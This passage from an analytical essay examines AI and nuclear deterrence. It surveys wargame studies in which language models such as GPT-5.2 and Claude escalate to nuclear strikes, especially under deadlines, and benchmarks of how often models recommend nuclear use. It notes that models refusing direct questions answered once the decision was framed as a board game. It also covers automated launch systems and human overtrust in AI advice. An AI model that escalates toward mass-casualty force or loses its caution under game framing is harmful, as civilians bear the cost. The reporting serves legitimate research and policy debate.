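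The ladder also made compromise difficult. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in exchange for two American promises, but no step on Payne's ladder let one side make a concession conditional on something from the other. The closest step was to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire, which meant stopping first. In a later study of nuclear policy questions, researchers let models reject the listed answers and suggest their own. All 14 suggestions on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, so a model that never makes a unilateral concession might still accept a trade.

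### Deadlines and a reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, in games with a deadline. Payne recorded the highest step that each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without using them, and 900 in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models but won six of eight games with deadlines.

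GPT-5.2's opponents in the open-ended games had learned that they could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 held 57% of the two sides' nuclear strength, but this gave it no advantage because its rivals didn't expect it to use the weapons. It issued 241 explicit conditional threats, compared with 34 from Claude, but often followed them with mild actions. Claude wrote that the gap between GPT-5.2's warnings and behaviour was destroying its credibility.

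Opponents who relied on the same reputation misjudged GPT-5.2 when there was a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was almost four points ahead and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won immediately. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

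GPT-5.2 may not have planned to exploit its reputation. Its stated reasons for a nuclear strike in a 15-turn contest over minerals were simpler: it was behind, the winner would take everything and there was no later turn in which to recover. A deadline like this reduces S, the value of restraint, because holding back means certain defeat. It can also reduce C, the loss from punishment, because the opponent has little or no time left to retaliate. With the usual B of 10, if S falls to −5 and C to 5, the threshold rises from 8% to 100%. A decision-maker that had been easy to deter would then act under almost any threat, even though it cared about losses as much as before.

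Payne suggests a different explanation, which is that human raters may have rewarded GPT-5.2 for cautious answers during training. This could have made it reluctant to escalate except in extreme circumstances. Even in its most severe attacks, the model wrote that it was avoiding population centres. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training caused this reluctance.

The deadline may not explain the whole change. The nine open-ended games used three scenarios about alliances and shifting power, while the twelve games with deadlines used four others, including the threatened first strike and the attempt to overthrow the government. Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced, but his list of open-ended games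 doesn't include them.

The other two models changed much less. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The deadline scenarios evidently didn't make every model more aggressive, although Claude and Gemini were already escalating so readily that they had less room to escalate further.

This result is a problem for governments that make threats, because compellence usually needs a deadline. An ultimatum might lead a model to escalate after weeks of restraint. However, Payne's deadlines came from the scenarios rather than from a rival. An ultimatum also differs from them because the target can usually avoid the punishment by complying.

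### Would people have played differently?

No human played Payne's game. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider it a mistake to treat games between models as substitutes for human wargames, which exist to study how people make judgements. They argue that such games provide evidence about language models but little about nuclear crises between humans. This is a strong objection to using the results to predict what a president would do, but less of a problem for predicting what a model would do.

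Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models' aggression may come from their training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because they want opponents to believe them. Officials' private doubts rarely become public, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. A model trained on this material would see many examples of standing firm and few of backing down. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie accept that it is uncertain, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than Claude when it had time.

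In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, former State Department official Chris McGuire says recent studies have found AI much more prone to nuclear use than humans in wargames. Payne's study can't support that comparison. The host replies that human players also seem to resort to nuclear weapons on the last day, which would resemble GPT-5.2's deadline effect. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, adds that much depends on what the game's designers want to test. For instance, if they want to study how to restore peace after a nuclear strike, they need someone to launch one.

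In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. A later paper quotes more cautious wording from the study, which says that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now long out of date. The study gives some reason to expect more aggression from a model than from an expert, but it did not measure how either responds as a threat becomes more credible.

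In another early simulation, by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and three co-authors in 2024, models controlled invented countries. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and a separate model described the results after each simulated day. Some games began after an invasion or a cyberattack, while others began with no incident. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. The games with no initial incident can be compared with those that began after an attack. But an attack is not a deterrent threat, because the country attacked can no longer prevent it by holding back.

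### Newer tests with different rules

Later work suggests that Payne's high rates of nuclear use depended heavily on his game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models advised a real nuclear-armed state on whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

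Payne's 95% is higher partly because it is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The remaining difference is large, and the scoring, the opponents and the instructions could all have contributed to it.

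Jensen and colleagues also tested how danger affected the models' choices. They left some questions unchanged and added two sentences to others, telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Three models became more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when these sentences were added. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. No model became significantly less likely to choose these options.

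The added danger seemed to provoke some models and restrain none. But deterrence depends on giving the state a choice, and the added sentences did not say that the danger would pass if it held back. The sentence about a nuclear strike may also have simply drawn attention to that option. The results are a reason for concern about how models respond when they are given no way to avoid a danger, but they do not show how models respond to a threat they can avoid by holding back.

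At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians or morality, and varied whether the country was losing, level or comfortably ahead.

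With English instructions, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was about to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when losing but never when level or ahead. Deterrence can't explain why it didn't launch in those cases, because the opponent had no way to punish it.

GPT-5.2 showed no such restraint in Touchent's game. Its caution in Payne's open-ended games, where the rival did have nuclear weapons, might therefore have been a response to the danger of retaliation. If so, it would be easier to deter than Payne's figures suggest. But the two games differ in too many ways to settle this. Touchent's used only a final move and set GPT-5.2 to low reasoning effort, while Payne's open-ended games gave it up to 40 turns.

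Putting the results for GPT-5.2 together shows how much depends on the test:

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | A nuclear-armed rival and up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with deadlines | A nuclear-armed rival and 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | A final move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

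Details as small as the language of the instructions can matter almost as much. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with English instructions and 17% with Japanese ones. When it was comfortably ahead, it launched in 40% of the ordinary English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with everything else still in English, produced 37%. A rival could know which model it faced without knowing that its operators had added such an instruction. Five of the nine models, however, launched in most runs in every language.

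### From a simulated leader to a deployed agent

Several of the nine models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in a board game. Their choices may therefore depend on treating the situation as a game, in which players are supposed to try to win. An agent reading real radar reports might be more careful. But armed forces whose model refused to discuss attacks would probably ask the developer to change it, and its caution might not survive the change.

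A deployed agent would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system because it may behave differently from the model alone. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor predictions of how often a military agent would heed a threat. Even if a government knew that its opponent used GPT-5.2, it could not tell whether the agent would be patient, as the model was in Payne's open-ended games, or strike before a deadline, as it did in the games with a time limit.

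The influence of the set-up is more likely to carry over to real military agents than any particular rate measured in simulations. A military agent would also receive a written objective, a description of the crisis and perhaps a time limit. If its owners judged it by the territory it held and told it to succeed before a certain date, they would recreate some of the conditions under which Payne's models refused to yield. If they used the same model to choose among options prepared by officials, its task would be more like the questions from Jensen and colleagues. The same model could therefore be much easier or harder to deter depending on its owners' choices.

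Payne has published his code, so other researchers could turn his game into a better test of deterrence. They could run each scenario with and without a threat, and separately vary how likely the rival is to carry it out and how much damage it would do. The score would have to count destroyed cities, and a player that had won the territory would still have to face retaliation. Human teams could play the same versions. If the models attacked less often as the chance of retaliation rose from 5% to 50%, they would be deterrable, even if they still never chose to surrender anything they already held.

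## Automated threats and the loss of the option to back down

Even an aggressive language model may respond to the risk of retaliation, but a system built to carry out a threat regardless of the consequences does not. Its designers choose a trigger, such as a nuclear explosion on their country's soil, and the system fires when it detects that trigger. It has no threshold probability because it never compares acting with refraining, so an enemy's warning that firing will destroy both countries cannot change what it does.

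A rival therefore has to deter people from building the system or switching it on. Those people may want it because giving up the option to back down makes their threats more believable.

### Schelling's little black box

Nuclear retaliation is hard to threaten believably because it comes too late to help. If a country loses several cities in a surprise attack, firing back won't restore them and may lead to the loss of the rest. An attacker may therefore doubt that the surviving leaders would retaliate. Pre-commitment solves this problem by having leaders bind themselves before an attack, when the threat can still prevent it.

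Johnson applies this reasoning to AI using Schelling's "little black box", a device that launches automatically if the enemy takes a specified step. He quotes Schelling's claim that the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". An enemy might take small risks to find out how determined a president is, but it would learn nothing by testing the box this way, because the box's response doesn't depend on determination.

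Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side would choose. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the other won't believe him, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip. Suppose each step he takes adds a 5% chance of a fall, and the other climber gives in once the total risk passes 8%. One step is not enough, but a second brings the risk to almost 10%, and the other climber gives in.

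A black box can serve either deterrence or compellence. A fixed trigger suits deterrence, because the enemy stays safe by not setting it off. For compellence, the box might go off on any day until the enemy gives in. Johnson also quotes Schelling on this second version, a box that "automatically engulfs us both in war" if the wrong combination comes up. Its owner has to be able to switch it off when the enemy complies, or complying won't make the enemy any safer.

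Johnson sees some advantages in automation. A clearly announced trigger reduces ambiguity, and nobody needs the resolve to carry out the threat. Backing down may also be less humiliating when the danger comes from a machine, because the crisis is less of a contest of wills. But cyberattacks or false data could trigger or disable the system. Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events and their adversaries' discipline, so they may mistake a real risk of accident for a bluff.

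### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built something close to a black box. West Hawaii Today's 2012 column on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, says that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985. It is also known as Dead Hand. Accounts by Schwartz and Horowitz, IEEE Spectrum, in *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, and ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, together give the following sequence:

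1. Someone in authority activated the system.
2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the military leadership in Moscow.
4. If the link worked, the system shut down and left the decision to the leadership.
5. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
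6. If those on duty decided to fire, they launched command missiles, which flew across the country and sent launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Perimeter therefore left the final decision to humans. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers in the bunker, while a summary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man. According to IEEE Spectrum, the person on duty might have been a government minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

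In principle, an enemy could still have deterred that officer, for example by threatening to destroy the surviving cities. But he would have received his authority only after a nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with Moscow, when the enemy would have had trouble reaching him and he would have had little reason to trust its promises. The design therefore left the decision to a person but removed most of the conditions in which a threat could influence him.

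Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders themselves easier to deter. According to the WarfareSims blog post *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, told Wired that the system was meant to stop an overeager leader from launching too early. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, instead of having to fire at once or risk dying before he could. His country could still retaliate if the warning proved true and he was killed. Both men had reason to present the project favorably, but their logic is sound.

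If Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, that would also explain why Moscow kept it secret, since such a system works even if the enemy has never heard of it. A deterrent has to be known to the enemy. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union's doomsday machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it.

### A dead hand for the United States

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose that the United States consider an automated system of its own because, they argue, American leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six.

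They discuss three ways to cope without automation. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when it learns of an imminent attack, or place missiles near its adversaries to push them into negotiations. Their fourth option is an AI that detects an attack, picks one of the responses the president has already approved, and orders it. Unlike Perimeter, it would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion or leave the final decision to an officer in a bunker.

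About five years later, their article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, also for War on the Rocks, described how a president might use it. Soon after the election, the president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary. A threat from the adversary could then change the response only if it persuaded the president to switch back to manual.

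O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the time pressure is exaggerated. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so leaders would have longer to react. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. He also doubts that software could cope with the information in a crisis, when an enemy would be feeding it false data and destroying its sensors. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a champion Go program learned through repeated play, which is impossible with nuclear war. O'Brien adds that a Go program also always knows where the stones are. He prefers cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed orders for submarine crews to open if the government has been destroyed.

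Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, adds that a country sure of being able to retaliate doesn't have to retaliate quickly. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. This is true, but their system wouldn't intercept the incoming missiles either, so it can save cities only by deterring the attack. An attacker who expects submarines to retaliate tomorrow has much the same reason to hold back as one who expects a computer to retaliate in six minutes. Automation would make retaliation more believable mainly if the attacker hoped to destroy the weapons or stop the order from reaching them. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, so its case for automation is weak.

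### Estonia in 2030

In three experiments in Britain, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. Participants read a hypothetical scenario in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

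In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version, the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they supported crossing it.

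| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit nuclear threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did the text say that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on belief in the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
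| Effect on willingness to back down | Up | Not statistically significant | Up about 9 points |
| Effect on fear of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that public belief rose by over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first study, automation raised the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%, but 42% to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version.

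The public's fear of accidents complicates the result. A threat works by making action more dangerous than restraint. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, but it had a slightly larger effect on the perceived danger of an accidental launch even if NATO stayed behind the line. Someone who compared only those two risks would have had no new reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage people to yield. This makes sense if yielding ends the crisis and Russia then switches the system off, but the scenario included no such assurance.

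### Readier to yield, but no more convinced

The members of Parliament (MPs) are harder to explain. Automation made them about nine points less likely to support crossing Putin's line, a net change of ten or eleven people. But they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions. They had also read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, which allowed another comparison:

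| Average among MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Mentioning nuclear weapons made the threat somewhat more believable, while handing it to a computer added almost nothing.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent even if he might not exist, because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. The loss from backing down over Estonia is limited, but the loss from a nuclear war might not be. The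 second explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, an automated threat makes a retreat easier to justify to voters.

If p in the formula stays the same, something else must explain why the MPs yielded. One explanation is that voters made the penalty for backing down smaller. The other is uncertainty, which changes nothing in the formula and matters only because of the dislike of unknown odds described earlier. If uncertainty is why the MPs yielded, an automated threat might influence a human leader more than it would a machine that uses averages.

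A third possibility is that MPs expected an automated attack to do more damage, because nobody could call it off after the first missile. The question was about the chance of at least one nuclear weapon being used, so the answers would not have reflected a fear of many more.

Something besides belief in the threat seems to have influenced the public too. In the first study, greater belief statistically accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. The rest may have come from fear of accidents or a general dislike of automated threats.

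The experiment measured opinions about a written scenario, and the MPs faced no real danger from either choice. They could also see exactly how the two explicit threats differed, which may have prompted some to answer differently, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little evidence of this problem. The results support the modest claim that automation can make some people more willing to yield.

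### Proving that the machine exists

In the scenario, intelligence agencies removed any doubt that Putin had switched the system on. A real government would have to convince its opponent that its system was on. The government is unlikely to share the program's code, because the opponent might find a weakness in it. A demonstration could show that the system works, but not that it is still on the next day.

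Even experts may not believe that a real system exists. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News.

A government that benefits from having such a machine can also benefit from pretending to have one, without risking an accident. Opponents know this and should discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz expect them to take the claim more seriously if the government is losing a war, distrusts its own generals, or has told the truth about automation before. A leader who announces the system publicly also risks audience costs if the claim turns out to be a bluff.

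The claim may not have to be very believable, however, if the human threat is almost enough by itself. Suppose an opponent thinks that a human leader would carry out the threat 5% of the time and that an automated system certainly would. If the opponent would hold back once it thought the threat was 8% likely to be carried out, it would need to see only slightly more than a 3% chance that the system is real and switched on. If it would hold back only at 80%, it would have to be about 79% sure that the system is real and switched on.

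A hidden off switch causes a similar problem. Any sensible leader would want one, and opponents can guess this. If they think a leader would use it nine times out of ten, they will expect a 10% chance of retaliation instead of a certainty. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence giving a computer the final decision from their later studies because an automated system might well include an override. Even without that sentence, the public found the automated threat more believable.

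### False alarms

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer component caused American warning displays to show a large Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening. Officers checked other sensors and concluded that the warning was false. A Soviet officer also judged a warning to be false in 1983. In an automated system, software would have to check such warnings. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is right.

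Perimeter had some protection against this kind of error. A false radar signal alone could not set it off, because it also needed evidence of an explosion and a dead link to Moscow. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act before any explosion, so it would depend much more on its sensors. They propose requiring several different algorithms to agree, and having a human step in if the algorithms disagree. This would catch many errors, but not those the algorithms have in common. The Go programs described earlier shared a weakness despite their different designs.

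Whether a country gains from automating retaliation depends on how often the system would fire by mistake. Suppose the country would lose 50 points if it were attacked and didn't retaliate, and 90 if it retaliated. If the humans in charge would not retaliate, the enemy attacks 10% of the time, for an average loss of 5. An automated system cuts the chance of attack to 2%, but any attack now leads to a loss of 90, for an average loss of 1.8. If a war started by mistake would also mean a loss of 90, the system is worth having only if its chance of starting one is below about 3.6%.

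If that chance is 0.1% a day, the risk is 1.3% when the system is switched on for a 13-day crisis and about 31% when it is left on for a year. This supports Lowther and McGiffin's plan to use automatic mode only in a crisis. But false alarms are most likely during a crisis, when aircraft and missiles are moving in unusual ways and sensors may be under attack.

A third party might also hack the system to cause a false alarm, or the enemy might hack it to prevent retaliation and then attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. A machine meant to guarantee retaliation could therefore invite a first strike if the enemy believed it could switch the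 machine off.

### What 29 players can show

Participants in the British experiments were told exactly what Russia had automated. In a real crisis, leaders may know only that a rival uses AI somewhere in its armed forces. In 2023, CSIS tested whether this uncertainty matters by running crisis games with 29 players who had at least ten years of national security experience.

They played Green, a fictional nuclear power defending its ally Orange against Purple, another nuclear power. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much or how Purple used it. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance without telling the players. The game began with a territorial dispute. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, and later attacked both Green and Orange with conventional weapons and hinted that it might use nuclear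 ones.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military force. CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's command network they wanted to attack or in how they rated the danger of nuclear escalation.

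There were too few players for this to show that the information had no effect. If about half the players were in each group, and half of each group chose a certain response, the margin of error on the difference would be about 36 percentage points. CSIS would probably have missed an effect as large as those among the British public and MPs. It would have needed about 270 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference.

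CSIS did find one statistically significant difference. After Purple's widespread attacks, players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know responded more aggressively with conventional weapons. Some of the second group argued for escalating to end the fighting. The effect might be real, but CSIS made at least six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the differences were real, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four.

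If the finding is real, it conflicts with the idea that uncertainty about a machine makes people back down. But the situations differed, because the MPs could avoid a nuclear attack by staying out of Estonia, while Purple had already attacked the players' own country. Uncertainty may encourage restraint when holding back looks safe and aggression when it doesn't. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and a condition in which the rival has no AI.

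### Two machines facing each other

An automated threat works because the other side can still back down. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins if her opponent still has his. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose one country programs an uncrewed convoy to sail through a disputed strait without stopping, and its missiles to retaliate if anyone sinks a ship. Its neighbour programs coastal batteries to sink anything that enters the strait. If the first country announces its plan early enough, the neighbour can leave the batteries off. But if both activate their systems at the same time and nobody can override them, the two countries will fight, even though each would have backed down if the other had activated its system first. Because moving first can make the other side back down, each has a reason to automate before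 the other does, and before anyone has checked the system properly.

Two systems that only retaliate are less dangerous, because neither launches unless something triggers it. But if one launches by mistake, the other will respond. A human government that received an urgent call explaining the error might hold back, at least if the damage was small. If each system has a 1% chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis, the two together have almost a 2% chance of starting a nuclear exchange that neither government ordered.

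### Deterring the people at the switch

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments could announce in advance that they will penalize any state found to be building an automated launch system, for example with economic sanctions. They also propose a treaty banning such systems, with each member writing the ban into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible, but a state that had publicly promised to comply would face greater consequences for breaking the ban.

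Governments could also make a rival less inclined to automate. A country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a surprise attack may decide against automation if it can build forces that would survive one. According to Lowther and McGiffin, when the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. A similar assurance might persuade another government that it doesn't need such a system, but it wouldn't help against a government that wants the system in order to seize territory.

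Threatening sanctions is safer than threatening to attack the system, because an attack might make its owner switch it on. But Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt leaders who are losing a conventional war. Sanctions take months to hurt, so a leader who expects to fall from power within a week has little reason to fear them.

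## Human leaders who take advice from AI

A government can use AI to inform decisions about war without giving it control of any weapons. The leader still decides, but she may rely on the AI's estimate of a rival's threat.

### What armed forces already use

Most military AI on the public record helps officers find targets and sort intelligence. The American Maven Smart System, for example, combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq War. The paper also cites a Bloomberg report that, during the 2026 war the United States and Israel fought against Iran, US Central Command used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had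 once taken hours or days.

Language models came into military use more recently. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements from late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI offered their models for American defence work. Scale AI promoted one version of Meta's Llama for planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". In February 2026, Axios reported that the American military had used Anthropic's Claude during the January raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which led to a standoff between the company and the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

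None of this shows a head of government asking a chatbot whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", although they admit that the claim is still speculative. They point to AI's spread through medicine and the courts, governments' fear of falling behind, and companies' interest in selling to them. These are good reasons to expect wider use, but leaders may not take the advice that companies want to sell. A model could also influence a president who never uses one, if an analyst several levels below her asked it to summarise a rival's speeches.

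Governments have paid little attention to this kind of influence except on nuclear weapons. In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding document that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Erskine and Miller note that international talks have otherwise focused on weapons and rarely considered software that advises on whether to start a war.

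### The officer who doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun, and he couldn't launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm.

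Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles. He also thought that a country starting a nuclear war would fire hundreds of missiles, not five. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches. Petrov said afterwards that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

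A false warning like this can cause deterrence to fail even when the leader is terrified of retaliation, because she can no longer be confident that holding back will keep her safe.

The computer that reported launches in 1983 couldn't argue with Petrov. Suppose he had been able to question a language model connected to the same satellites. When he objected that five missiles made no sense, it could have replied that five might be enough to kill the leadership in Moscow before a larger attack. When he pointed out that radar showed no missiles, it could have replied that they were still below the horizon. Both replies would have sounded reasonable, and Petrov might have lost confidence in his two best arguments within a minute, even though he had no new evidence that the missiles existed.

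A better system might instead have helped him by comparing the satellites' position with the angle of the sun and listing reflected light as a likely cause before he had to think of it. The danger comes from systems that become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

People also remember Petrov because he was right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the opposite error in 2003. The established practice for American Patriot missile batteries was to rely on the automated settings, and failures in automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three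 people. A human in the loop can therefore correct a machine's mistake, approve it or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### How often people follow bad advice

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators didn't look especially alarming, but participants also received a 67% estimate of a launch and a recommendation to strike, both written by the student but presented as an AI's.

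Among participants whose adviser had been reliable in the earlier crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an adviser and 9.1% of those who had seen the adviser make one glaring mistake. These percentages fit groups of about 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main result depends on roughly eight extra launches. Most participants also had no relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human. Still, in this sample, a single visible mistake was enough to remove the effect. Petrov's distrust of a new system may have protected him in the same way, though someone who has learned to distrust an adviser may also ignore a true warning.

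*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger tendency to defer to AI advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had told them it was fallible, and it disagreed at random with half of their answers.

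| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Participants resisted the robot's advice somewhat more when they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they took the killing seriously. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right, and leaders judging a threat often don't find out either. But the task tested memory for flashing pictures, and there was again no human adviser for comparison.

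Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. Participants answered, received an opinion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

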